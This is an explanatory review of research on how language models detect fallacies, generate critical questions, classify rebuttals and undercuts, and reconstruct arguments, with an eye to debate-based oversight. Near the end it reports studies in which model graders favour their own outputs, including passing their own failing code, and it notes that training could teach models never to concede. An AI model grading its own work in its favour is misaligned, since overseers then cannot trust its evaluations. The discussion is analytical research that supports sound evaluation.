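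Some researchers treat a fallacy as the misuse of an argumentation scheme. For example, an appeal to expert opinion about the climate is legitimate if the person cited is a climatologist, but not if they are a talk-show host. Benchmarks for fallacy detection contain many bad appeals to authority but few good ones. Two annotators examined 183 supposedly non-fallacious examples from four benchmarks and found only three that made legitimate use of a scheme associated with one of the fallacies. A detector could therefore score well by treating every appeal to authority as a fallacy.

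To test this, Singh and colleagues took fallacious comments on news articles and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two new arguments on the same topic as each comment. One made legitimate use of the comment's scheme, and the other was meant to make legitimate use of a different scheme. Each detector chose between eight fallacies and "none". ModernBERT, a small model trained on the original comments, labelled 85.9 per cent of the different-scheme arguments with the fallacy corresponding to their scheme, so it identified the scheme but classified its use as fallacious.

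The table shows how often each detector wrongly reported a fallacy.

| Detector | Ordinary non-fallacious comments (%) | Legitimate arguments using the fallacy's scheme (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on the dataset | 16.6 | 58.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 53.9 | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 24.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, prompted | 32.5 | 33.0 |

Most of the test arguments were legitimate. Three annotators checked 72 of the same-scheme arguments and confirmed 67. Only 77.5 per cent of the sampled different-scheme arguments passed a similar check, so some of the detectors' objections to them were probably correct.

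The result is convincing for ModernBERT but less so for the stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 62 per cent of the legitimate arguments, even without step-by-step reasoning. When the prompt asked only whether an argument was fallacious, both Claude models flagged the same-scheme arguments less often than ordinary comments, so having to name the fallacy seems to have caused some of the errors. False alarms also don't measure how well a detector catches real fallacies.

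The figures also do not show how well these models would label schemes in ordinary debate, because Singh and colleagues used only eight categories and Gemini wrote each argument to fit a particular scheme. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) points out that Walton's schemes cover only some fallacies and do not correspond to them one-to-one.

### Generating critical questions

Schemes can also help a model question an argument. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024) asked two small models, Llama-2-13B and Zephyr-13B, to write critical questions about 21 passages from political debates. They counted only 28 per cent of the 495 questions as relevant and valid. The true share may be higher, because they could not validate questions about arguments that earlier annotators had left unmarked. In the worst cases, the models questioned claims that the speaker did not hold.

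The researchers also wrote questions for the same passages by filling in Walton's templates. The template questions were more often about exceptions and the reliability of sources, while the models' questions were more often about consequences and definitions. Only a quarter of the models' valid questions matched a template question, which suggested that the two methods could complement each other.

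A larger test followed. For *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025), Calvo Figueras and Agerri collected 220 debate passages and about 5,000 questions, some from templates and some from Llama-3-70B. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled each question according to whether its answer could undermine an argument in the passage:

- A useful question could challenge one of the arguments.
- An unhelpful question is valid but unlikely to challenge anything.
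- An invalid question can't challenge the passage, perhaps because it is too general or misreads the speaker.

In one passage, a speaker claims that a form of capitalism was not generating "sufficient surpluses". Asking how to define and measure such surpluses is useful, asking what the speaker means by "the developed world" is unhelpful, and asking whether the argument supports socialist policies is invalid. These distinctions are not always obvious, and two annotators applying them reached a kappa of 0.54.

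In the test, a model writes three questions for each of 34 passages, and its score is the percentage of those questions that are judged useful. To judge a question, a program or another language model looks for a labelled question that asks for the same information and gives the new question the same label. Questions without a match count as not useful, so this method slightly understates performance.

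The researchers tested eleven models from 2024 and early 2025, none specially trained for the task. Averaged over three matching methods, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56.7, o4-mini 54.1, GPT-4o 53.7 and the open model Gemma 2 27B 53.4. The lowest score was 41.8. One question is worth about one point, so the top four models are within roughly three questions of each other. Stronger models may do considerably better now. The researchers made the test fairly hard by choosing passages with a relatively even mix of labels. Only 43 per cent of the existing questions about these passages were useful, compared with 67 per cent for the others.

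Models were much worse at recognizing useful questions when they had no labelled examples to compare them with. When the researchers asked three models to apply the annotation guidelines directly, agreement with people never exceeded a kappa of 0.1. Changing the prompts, adding examples and further training made little difference. This is directly relevant to oversight because a judge has to decide which objections matter without labelled answers to consult.

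### Whether scheme templates improved the questions

*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition in which thirteen teams used the same 34 passages. This time, people judged the questions that had no match. The winning system scored 67.6, meaning 69 of its 102 questions were useful. The runner-up had 64 useful questions, and the better of the two baseline systems had 54.

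*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry. One language model wrote eight questions about a passage, four of them with the help of scheme descriptions and question templates, and a second model chose the best three. GPT-4o filled both roles there, although the team did most of its development with small open models.

Before the competition, Favero and colleagues tested whether the templates helped on 79 other passages, using Llama 3.1 8B to write questions and Gemma 2 9B to select them. Human annotators had already labeled the schemes in these passages, so the models didn't have to identify them. The table gives the percentage of useful questions.

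| Scheme information | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| All relevant schemes in one prompt | 53.4 | 56.5 |
| A separate prompt for each scheme | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| One prompt with schemes and one without | 54.0 | 62.4 |

Templates alone did not help. Combining both kinds of prompt raised the score to 62.4, and 81 per cent of the selected questions came from the prompt with schemes. That preference is weak evidence of quality, because the selecting model's instructions also described the schemes. The gain may also be partly luck. In another experiment, Favero and colleagues ran the combined method three times on a larger set of passages, with the same number of questions per prompt, and it averaged only 57.2. Reducing the number of questions from six to four per prompt gave 59.3.

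The other teams' results were also mixed. Three of the top four used schemes, but two teams tried them and dropped them because they saw too little benefit. One of the two found that the templates made questions rigid. The overview likewise reports that scheme-based systems tended to produce less varied questions. On this evidence, templates don't improve the average question, though they may add some that a model would otherwise miss.

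Choosing between questions was a larger problem than writing them. With four questions from each prompt, a perfect selector would have reached 93.5 per cent. Gemma reached 59.3 per cent, only slightly better than the 55.9 per cent from picking at random. One team in the competition had two models debate whether a question was useful and a third decide, but this worked less well than asking a single model.

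Some systems also misread who was arguing for what. In one passage, a debate moderator challenged Donald Trump. The task was to question the moderator's argument, but many systems wrote questions that challenged Trump instead. A template can't prevent this mistake if the model fills it with the wrong person's claim.

### Questioning a model about its own argument

In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) used critical questions to examine how well models defend their moral decisions. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas that had no clearly preferable answer.

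1. The model gives a verdict and a justification. The researchers also collect the reasoning it produced beforehand, or a summary of it, where they can read it.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main scheme in each text, usually from a list of 13, and adapts its critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The original model answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score the defence. They consider whether its claims are acceptable, whether they are relevant, and whether they give sufficient reason for the conclusion.

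Overall, 18.2 per cent of scored defences failed on at least one measure. The failure rate was 1.0 per cent for GPT-5.4, 4.3 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50.6 per cent for Llama 3.3 and 54.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two judges agreed on 89.6 per cent of pass-or-fail decisions. Because most defences passed, the judges would have agreed about 70 per cent of the time by chance, so kappa is roughly 0.65.

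Most failures came from models qualifying their claims under questioning, and only 2.1 per cent of defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one. This is a serious limitation for oversight, because a model that confidently defended a bad decision could outscore one that accepted a good objection, and training on such scores might teach models never to concede.

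The study also found that a model's justification often used a different scheme from its earlier reasoning. The schemes matched on 58 to 80 per cent of dilemmas, depending on the model. The largest shift was from value-based practical reasoning, which weighs actions against values, to arguments from consequences. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models recast their reasoning when presenting it to a reader. Some of the apparent changes may instead be inconsistent labelling, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned every scheme label and these two categories are easy to confuse.

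In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose a different use for critical questions. TRACE is a format for recording the reasoning behind an AI agent's actions. Its contents include the type of claim, the evidence for it, the tests applied, anything missing and the verdict. Some of the tests come from argumentation schemes. The agent may not save a memory or proceed with a plan until such a record exists.

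Chang and Chang illustrate this with an invented example of a rescue during a flood. A predictive model assigns high confidence to a plan's success, although its own reliability scores suggest otherwise. In the record, the decision is put on hold and a drone observation is requested, after which the system approves a different route. Chang and Chang leave the evaluation to future work. A TRACE record could help a judge see which critical questions remain unanswered, but only if the software or person filling it in has understood the argument. No results yet show how often that would happen.

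### Could a weak judge use a checklist?

Critical questions are appealing because people can ask them without being experts. The owner of the brick house can ask what Whitlock said, and whether she was talking about old brick, without knowing anything about mortar. In a debate, one side would have to answer and the other could challenge the answer. The judge might then notice a missing quotation or an irrelevant qualification that neither side would otherwise have mentioned.

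The critical questions would be less reliable for scoring arguments. Some objections are fatal and others trivial, and the models in the question-writing experiments were poor at telling which was which. A strong debater may also have a fluent answer to every question, as GPT-5.4 nearly always did in the accountability study. If almost every argument passes, the questions won't help the judge tell true conclusions from false ones. A judge could also be too strict, and distrust every appeal to an expert because such appeals can be fallacious.

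Giving debaters a short list of questions to answer therefore seems more promising than grading their arguments pass or fail. None of these studies measured whether such a list makes a weak judge's verdicts more accurate. Researchers could test this in a debate experiment by giving half the judges the critical questions for each side's main argument and the other half an equally long list of general questions.

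## Identifying rebuttals and undercutting objections

A critical question, such as whether an expert is biased, only raises the possibility of a weakness. An objection claims that the weakness is there, and its effect depends on which part of the argument it attacks. Pirozelli and colleagues use a two-sentence example: "The lawn is wet. Therefore, it rained." They give the first and last of these objections:

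- "The lawn isn't wet at all" attacks the premise.
- "The rain gauge is empty" attacks the conclusion, so it is a rebuttal.
- "The sprinkler ran overnight" attacks the inference, so it is an undercut.

Someone who raises the sprinkler objection accepts that the lawn is wet and does not deny that it rained. But if the objection is right, the wet lawn is no longer a good reason to think that it rained.

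### How undercuts differ from rebuttals

The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, explains the difference between rebutting and undercutting with an example about swans. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white. Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark makes Herbert's word a poor reason to believe anything about swans. It gives a listener no reason to doubt that Herbert made the claim, or to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident.

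If someone argues that it rained because the lawn is wet, evidence that it stayed dry rebuts the argument, while evidence that the sprinkler was on undercuts it. Rebuttals work in both directions, since evidence of rain also counts against any argument that it stayed dry. An undercut works in only one direction, because a wet lawn is no reason to think the sprinkler was off. A rebuttal also opposes every argument for the same conclusion, while an undercut affects a single inference. If a neighbour heard rain in the night, the sprinkler doesn't weaken her testimony.

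An objection's type can depend on which step of the argument is being considered. In the bus argument, "we should not count on the 7:40 bus" is the conclusion of one step and a premise of the next, whose conclusion is that we should take a taxi. An objection to that claim is a rebuttal of the first step and a premise attack on the second.

Reconstructing an argument can also change the type of an objection to it. Pollock points out that nobody can rationally reject the conclusion of a deductive argument without rejecting a premise, so a valid reconstruction leaves no inference to undercut. If an engine completes the lawn argument with "if the lawn is wet, it rained", the sprinkler becomes a counterexample to that premise. The objection still works, but the speaker can fairly reply that they never said wet lawns always mean rain.

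### Other meanings of "rebuttal"

Pirozelli and colleagues use "rebuttal" for any direct challenge to a statement, such as "The lawn isn't wet at all." *Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts* (2019) describes a similarly broad category in the microtext corpus, a set of 112 short annotated arguments, where a rebuttal may attack a premise or a conclusion.

Other researchers use a separate term, "undermining", for attacks on premises. The term is part of ASPIC+, a formal system for representing arguments that *AKReF* (Bhattacharjee and Anand, 2025) builds on. The online discussion system in *Decision Making with Argumentation Graphs* (2019) also uses the term.

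| | "The lawn isn't wet" | "The rain gauge is empty" | "The sprinkler ran" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollock | – | Rebutting | Undercutting |
| ASPIC+ | Undermining | Rebutting | Undercutting |
| Microtext corpus | Rebuttal | Rebuttal | Undercut |
| Pirozelli and colleagues | Rebuttal | Rebuttal | Undercut |

A model's score on microtext "rebuttals" does not show whether the model can distinguish an attack on a premise from an attack on a conclusion.

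### Working out which arguments stand

Once a reader knows which arguments attack which, a simple procedure gives the outcome. It comes from Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung's framework ignores what the arguments say and records only a set of arguments and a list of attacks between them. Take these three:

- A: The lawn is wet, so it rained.
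- B: The sprinkler ran overnight, so the wet lawn doesn't show that it rained.
- C: The water was off all night, so the sprinkler did not run.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. A set of arguments defends an argument if it contains an attack on each of that argument's attackers. Let F(S) be all the arguments that the set S defends. The procedure starts from the empty set and applies F until nothing changes:

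F(∅) = {C}

F({C}) = {A, C}

F({A, C}) = {A, C}

C is accepted because nothing attacks it, and A is accepted because C defeats A's only attacker. Dung calls the final set the grounded extension. It contains the arguments a cautious reasoner would accept.

Now suppose the reader misses that C attacks B, perhaps because C mentions the water supply and not the sprinkler. Nothing on the list then attacks B, so the procedure gives {B, C}, which reverses the verdict on A. The reader also accepts both that the sprinkler ran and that it had no water.

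The procedure does not check whether C is true. In Dung's example, two people from countries at war each blame the other's government for blocking negotiations by refusing to recognise their own. The first speaker then calls the other government terrorist, and wins because the exchange stops there. In a debate with a fixed number of turns, the last speaker has the same advantage unless the judge checks whether the final claim is believable.

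### Recording an undercut as a rebuttal

A reader can notice an attack but misjudge its type. If the reader records B as the claim that it did not rain, B attacks every argument for rain, and each of those arguments attacks B in return. The table shows the effect, where D is the neighbour's report that she heard rain.

| Arguments | B recorded as an undercut | B recorded as a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
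| A, B | B stands | None stands |
| A, B, C | A and C stand | A and C stand |
| A, B, D | B and D stand | None stands |

In the first row, the mistake helps the person defending A, because it turns a successful objection into a stalemate. Pollock describes a similar stalemate, in which one reliable person says it is raining and another says it is not. A listener who knows nothing else should believe neither. In the last row, the mistake hurts the defender. The neighbour's report should have been enough to establish that it rained, but B now appears to contradict it.

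Some systems, including ASPIC+, can break such ties by ranking one argument above another, but the mistake would still credit the critic with a claim they never made. A defender could refute that claim by citing the neighbour, and a judge might then award the defender the point without noticing that the wet lawn was poor evidence.

A short program can run Dung's procedure without error, so the hard part is listing the attacks. Models did this poorly in Baba and Chudziak's tests on student essays, even when given the correct statements.

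### What stance classification measures

Models do much better at identifying which side an argument supports. In the tests by Pietroń and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5.2 scored 91.9 per cent on Args.me (arguments from debate websites) and 78.0 per cent on UKP (sentences about controversial topics). Guessing would score 50 and 33.3 per cent respectively.

On UKP, the error that GPT-5.2 and two open models made most often was treating a neutral statement as an argument. On the death penalty, neutral statements that the models read as opposition made up 43.2 per cent of all errors. On marijuana, the most common error was reading neutral statements as support. The models may have been relying partly on what people usually say about a topic.

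Other errors came from arguments that make their point indirectly. The models missed implied criticism about 813 times, and about 1,392 errors involved irony or counterfactual reasoning. For example, one sentence is a question about why schools should force uniforms on students who dislike them. One of the open models, gpt-oss-120b, did not identify this as an argument against uniforms.

The models also misclassified sentences with complex structure. About 1,291 errors occurred in sentences with words such as "because" or "therefore", and about 6,876 in sentences with words such as "but" or "although". Pietroń and colleagues attribute the second group to misread contrasts. That explanation is doubtful for many of these errors, since 4,342 were neutral sentences that the models took for arguments, and a model can misclassify a sentence containing "but" for some other reason.

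GPT-5.2 was the best of the three models at identifying what a statistic was meant to show. It was weakest on sentences with several parts, where it sometimes misidentified the main conclusion.

Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the original labels. The researchers re-examined all 442 sentences about abortion for which GPT-5.2's answers differed from those labels. They considered 205 of them borderline, and their new labels matched GPT-5.2's answers in 87 cases. Using the new labels would raise its accuracy on the 2,000 sentences in that test from about 78 to 82 per cent. But the researchers did not re-examine the sentences for which GPT-5.2's answers matched the original labels, and some of those labels may also be wrong.

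### Why finding the target is harder

All three objections to the lawn argument would probably get the same stance label, "against". To tell them apart, a model has to identify the parts of the argument, including any unstated premises, and then decide which part each objection targets. The full version of the bus argument, with the taxi and the café, has six statements and four inferences, which makes ten possible targets, compared with two possible stances. Topic and tone often reveal a stance but help little in choosing among ten targets.

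Undercuts are especially hard to identify because they target an inference rather than a statement in the text. For example, "The sprinkler ran overnight" contradicts neither sentence of the lawn argument, and a reader has to know that sprinklers make lawns wet to see why it is relevant.

One of the UKP sentences reads, "Should we ban birth control altogether then since we'd be killing a 'human'?" The annotators labelled it as supporting abortion, but one of the open models labelled it as opposing. Even the correct stance label leaves out that the writer is attacking a principle behind the opponents' argument, by suggesting that this principle would also rule out contraception.

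### Human ratings of counterarguments

Writing a good counterargument requires finding something to attack, so it might seem a better test. Ajjour and colleagues had four open models respond to 50 posts from Change My View, a web forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Each model responded to each post twice, once after training on this task and once after training only on other tasks. Three annotators rated the 400 responses from 1 to 5.

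| Model | Opposes the post, trained on this task | Opposes the post, trained on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-22B | 3.49 | 2.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.19 | 2.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.12 | 2.75 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2.47 | 2.43 |

On this scale, 3 means that the response partially opposes the post, and 4 means that it largely does. The best model scored about halfway between the two. It also scored 3.49 for whether its responses were arguments at all, but only 2.67 for covering the evidence and key phrases it was given. These models are fairly small, and the leading models of 2026 would probably do better.

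The annotators judged only whether a response took the opposite side, so their ratings don't show whether it addressed the post's argument. In the sample from their instructions, the writer of the post argues that quoting a constitutional amendment cannot settle what the law *should* be, but concedes that existing law affects how hard a change would be. The response is that amendments are the law of the land, that changing them means persuading a majority, and that an idea that can't persuade a majority is not a good one. An annotator could reasonably say that this opposes the post, but most of it repeats what the writer had already conceded.

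### The shortage of labelled attacks

Researchers have few examples for training or testing models to identify rebuttals and undercuts. ArgBench has several tasks in which a model chooses between "support" and "attack", but none has a label for undercuts. In *A Corpus for Argumentative Writing Support in German* (2020), annotators found 8,291 supporting relations in 1,000 student peer reviews and only 254 attacks, or 3 per cent.

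The microtexts contain a larger share of attacks than student essays do. *A Corpus of Deep Argumentative Structures as an Explanation to Argumentative Relations* (2017) counts 357 relations in 89 microtexts, including 84 rebuttals (in the broad sense) and 49 undercuts. But people wrote these texts for a controlled experiment, and *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* describes the smaller proportion in student essays as more realistic.

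The realistic proportion of attacks depends on the setting. Essay writers mostly argue for their own side, while debaters spend much of their time attacking each other's arguments. In the discussion system mentioned above, most arguments other than opening positions are attacks, probably because the software keeps presenting users with counterarguments. Performance on essays may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model would follow a debate.

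Bhattacharjee and Anand say that researchers could not detect undercuts in existing datasets because annotators had not marked the inferences. This is true of the student essays but not of the microtexts. They look for words such as "because" and "therefore", and treat each inference they find as a separate item that an objection can attack. They illustrate the method with one essay. The method would miss any inference without such a word, including the one in "We shouldn't count on the 7:40 bus tomorrow. It's a public holiday."

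### Evidence on detecting undercuts

The most direct evidence comes from the textbook test of Pirozelli and colleagues' pipeline, where undercuts received an average rating of 2.90 out of 3. But only eight of the 42 arguments contained undercuts, and the rating guide assigns a 3 when no undercut is needed, so a system that never reported one could have scored about 2.6. The average on the eight arguments with undercuts may have been as low as 2.5, where 2 means partially correct.

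One of the textbook arguments has the same shape as A, B and C. A guard saw nothing, so the thieves did not take the long corridor. The guard may have been asleep, which would undercut that inference, but this is unlikely because he is a serious professional. The published reconstruction combines this possibility and its dismissal in a single statement, then adds an unstated premise that makes the statement a reason to trust the guard's evidence. The final conclusion is right, but the undercut no longer appears as a separate objection, and a critic reading the graph might not think to raise it again.

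Some debate systems have no clear way to represent an undercut, even if a model recognises one. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) draws on ASPIC+'s types of attack for debates between language models. Each agent keeps a graph of its evidence, assumptions and claims, each with a strength from 0 to 1. Objections in this graph target statements, never the links between them. If someone objects to the inference from a wet lawn to rain by pointing out that a sprinkler was on, the objection would have to count against either the wet lawn or the rain.

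The system also limits the strength of each claim to that of the weakest item it depends on. This suits linked premises but not convergent ones. If the timetable premise had a strength of 0.2 and the premise about Nina's knee had 0.9, the strength of the claim about the bus could not exceed 0.2. Withdrawing the timetable premise would raise the limit to 0.9, so an agent could strengthen its position by giving up a weak but genuine reason.

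Debate depends heavily on objections to inferences, as Irving and colleagues' long proof and Li and colleagues' protocol both show. None of the tests above measures how reliably a current model can identify such objections in ordinary prose. Eight arguments are too few to measure this, because even a model that handled seven of them correctly could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 50 per cent to nearly 100.

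## Checking a reconstruction when several readings are defensible

The speaker in the bus argument may have assumed that the 7:40 does not run on public holidays, or that it runs but is packed. If a test's answer key lists only the timetable premise, a model that supplies the crowding premise gets no credit, although a reader could defend either. Gemechu and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions partly because several statements could often fill the same gap. This problem is harder to avoid in tests with open answers.

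Betz and Richardson (2021) observe in *DeepA2* that a text typically has several equally legitimate reconstructions. In one of their examples, a passage argues that destroying human embryos is unethical because it is wrong to kill innocent human beings intentionally. The missing premise could be that an embryo is an innocent human being, or that if killing innocent human beings is wrong, then so is killing an embryo. Both versions are valid and keep the author's reason and conclusion. But the first gives a critic an explicit claim about what an embryo is to dispute, while the second leaves that claim unstated.

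### Validity, faithfulness and overlap

Betz and Richardson attribute much of this rivalry to a conflict between producing a logically good argument and accounting for what the text says. Improving a reconstruction in one respect often makes it worse in the other. AAR, for example, achieved perfect validity but poor faithfulness.

Most benchmarks measure overlap with a reference answer and don't directly measure validity or faithfulness. A high score therefore means that the model read the text the same way as whoever wrote the reference answer, which may itself be invalid or unfaithful.

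Automatic tests can also be narrower than their names suggest. For example, Betz and Richardson's test for circularity only checks whether a premise is identical to the conclusion, so an argument that assumed its conclusion in different words would pass.

### The moral-argument reconstruction test

A test from July 2026 shows how much these differences can affect a score. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) wanted to examine moral reasoning separately from moral opinions, both of which affect a model's verdict on a dilemma. They had argued in *Position* (2026) that many tests of moral reasoning really measure whether a model shares people's values.

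One model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned passages from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles into explicit premises and conclusions. The articles covered consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Experts then reviewed the arguments and removed about a third, for reasons such as an unfaithful paraphrase or a trivial conclusion.

Each remaining argument was turned into up to two questions. One gave the premises and asked for the conclusion, and the other did the reverse. The model also saw either the whole article or just the source paragraph, sometimes with the name of the theory or some definitions added to the paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers by comparing their meaning with the reference, so an answer worded differently could still be marked correct.

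Twelve models had F1 scores, averaged over three runs, between 0.39 (DeepSeek-R1) and 0.51 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Extra context made little difference. Every model did better at finding premises than conclusions, by about 0.08 on average. Kierans and colleagues suggest that premises are easier because a model can find them in the passage, whereas a conclusion requires combining several premises. The scoring may also have contributed, because each conclusion question had only one right answer and every additional guess lowered the score.

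### How correct answers lost points

The researchers first wondered whether models were refusing to engage with moral theories they disagreed with. They read Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning from the test and found that it kept to the task, but that points were lost for three other reasons.

The most common on conclusion questions was over-listing. The prompt told the model to include all the conclusions that the premises supported, but the key contained only one. If a model lists k conclusions and one of them matches, its precision is 1/k and its recall is 1, so

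F1 = 2 × (1/k) × 1 / (1/k + 1) = 2 / (k + 1).

Models often listed three to six conclusions. Even a model that always included the right one would score only 0.50 if it listed three and 0.29 if it listed six. The published scores are close to these.

Another cause was splitting a conclusion in two. One reference argument has these premises, in shortened form:

1. False belief is bad in itself, even if it causes no pain.
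2. Deception and breaking promises cause false beliefs, or are attempts to cause them.
3. Acts that cause something bad in itself are wrong, unless other factors override this.

The reference conclusion is that deception and breaking promises are both wrong, even when they cause no pain or loss of pleasure. Suppose a model splits this into two statements, one about deception and one about breaking promises, which together are equivalent to the reference. The grader compares each statement separately with the whole reference, but each covers only half of it. If neither matches, precision is 0 out of 2, recall is 0 out of 1, and F1 is 0, although the same two statements joined with "and" would have scored 1.

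The third cause was abstraction, where a model gave a more general conclusion than the reference did. This is harder to excuse, although the broader conclusion may sometimes be a fair reading of the passage.

The reference argument about promises is also invalid. Its third premise, like the encyclopedia passage, allows for overriding factors, but its conclusion does not. The premises leave open that a lie told for a good enough reason is not wrong. A model that kept the qualification would have given a valid argument that was more faithful to the passage, but it might still have failed to match the key.

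### Changing the instructions

Kierans and colleagues then varied the prompt on five models, some of them newer. Telling a model how many premises the reference contained had the largest effect. The table gives F1 scores for premise questions.

| Model | Asked for all premises | Told how many to give | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.488 | 0.665 | 0.177 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.519 | 0.679 | 0.160 |
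| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.510 | 0.662 | 0.152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.461 | 0.604 | 0.143 |

When a model gives the same number of premises as the key, precision and recall are normally equal, so a score of 0.66 means about two premises in three matched. This score is easier to interpret than the original scores. However, the number of premises is a clue to how the key divides the argument, and nobody reconstructing an ordinary text would have that clue.

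Asking for only the most likely conclusion had mixed results. GPT-5.1's score rose to 0.667, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell to 0.200, so the conclusion it gave matched the key only one time in five. Adding a paragraph that explained what counts as an argument raised three models' scores by 0.07 to 0.11 when the prompt also named the theory, but Gemini's score hardly changed.

All five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68 with the instructions that worked best for each. Those scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each model's best instructions after seeing the results. In a fairer comparison, every model received the same instructions, which explained the scoring and stated the number of premises, and the average score rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

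GPT-5.1 still led by about 0.09, mostly because it scored 0.73 on conclusion questions while the other models scored between 0.44 and 0.52. So the original instructions explain much of the low scores, but probably not all of the differences between models.

### Did the models remember the arguments?

The researchers also removed the source passage from the conclusion questions, leaving the premises and sometimes the name of the theory. This barely lowered the scores and often raised them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained between 0.13 and 0.27, and GPT-5.1 rose from 0.544 to 0.679 when the prompt named the theory. The Claude models changed little. Without the passage, Claude Opus 4.5 had a recall of 0.797 and a precision of 0.344, so it usually found the right conclusion but gave wrong ones along with it.

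Kierans and colleagues conclude that the models had learned these well-known arguments in training, and that the passage distracted them by suggesting extra claims. This is plausible, since the encyclopedia is a standard reference work that is free online.

But the models may have inferred the conclusion from the premises alone. In the argument from deontology, one premise is that a right forbids using other people's bodies, labour or talents to benefit others, and the conclusion is that one must never use people in this way without their consent. A model could work that out without having seen the argument before. To separate memory from inference, researchers would need to repeat the test with arguments new to the models.

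In either case, these questions did not test whether a model could find a conclusion by reading a passage, so a high score on them is weak evidence that the model could reconstruct an unfamiliar author's argument.

### How far to trust a model grader

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded faithfulness in the GAAR study, where a human expert accepted 89.5 per cent of its verdicts on which of two reconstructions was more faithful. In the moral-argument test, its grades agreed with one person's at a kappa of about 0.52. The two figures are not comparable, because only kappa corrects for chance agreement.

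The same kappa can correspond to very different rates of raw agreement. If two graders each mark half of all answers as matches, a kappa of 0.52 means that they agree on 76 per cent of answers. If they each mark 90 per cent as matches, the same kappa means that they agree on 91 per cent. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators agreed unanimously on 84 per cent of items but had a kappa of only 0.25. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends publishing confidence intervals and the patterns of disagreement alongside such figures. Neither figure for Claude comes with a confidence interval.

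Both figures may also be too favourable. Kierans and colleagues chose Claude because it matched the human grades best among the graders they tried, and choosing a grader this way tends to overstate how well it matches them. Their human grades covered only answers from GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B, so Claude might be less reliable with other models' phrasing. In the GAAR study, the expert checked Claude's verdicts instead of choosing independently, which may have made agreement more likely.

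Another concern is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 both ran the GAAR engine and graded its output. Models often favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every model ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names made little difference.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found self-preference bias even when a program could check whether an answer was right. On a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.78 times as likely to pass its own failing answers as those of unrelated models, and GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely. Claude showed no such preference on two other tests. The bias was worst when a grader had to choose between two outputs, which is how the GAAR study measured faithfulness. However, Pombal and colleagues did not test Claude or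 GPT-5 in that format.

Self-preference cannot explain GAAR's large lead over AAR, because both engines ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It could have affected the close comparison with GPT-5.2, and the human check would not have revealed this, since the expert examined only pairs from Claude. But when Ryu and colleagues ran GAAR on 13 models or settings and had Claude compare the results, GPT-5.2 won the tournament. Any preference Claude had for its own work was evidently too weak to prevent this.

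A subtler problem with GAAR is that the engine revises each reconstruction until Claude considers it faithful, so Claude is unlikely to object to the same features when it grades the result. If Claude doesn't notice during revision that the engine has turned independent reasons into linked ones, it can miss this again when grading. A different grader or a panel would help. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of models from five families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

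### Human scores and annotator agreement

Kierans and colleagues didn't have any people answer their questions, so nobody knows what a good score would be. If moral philosophers scored 0.9, the models would have a lot of room to improve, but if they scored 0.5, the problem would more likely be the answer key and the grader. The philosophers would need the same instructions as the models, because a person who did as told and listed every supported conclusion would lose points too.

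A model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other, as Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Researchers sometimes use agreement between annotators as a substitute for a human score and wrongly assume that no model can exceed it. In the simplest simulation, two annotators gave yes-or-no labels with some randomness, and a model learned from their labels. The model's agreement with the annotators had a kappa of about 0.35, compared with 0.16 between the annotators themselves.

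A small example shows how this can happen. Say that 70 per cent of annotators would call a certain sentence a claim and 30 per cent would call it a premise. Two annotators chosen at random will agree with probability

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

A model that always answers "claim" will agree with a randomly chosen annotator 70 per cent of the time. If the answer key uses the majority vote of a large group, the model will almost always be right, and it will do better than the annotators because its answers don't vary as theirs do.

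Low agreement among annotators is still informative. In Richie and colleagues' simulations, models tended to score lower when annotators agreed less, and a model could score below the annotators if it lacked information they used. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that uncertain labels make it hard to tell experts from non-experts. If each reference label has only a 60 per cent chance of being right, expected accuracy is about 60 per cent for both people and models.

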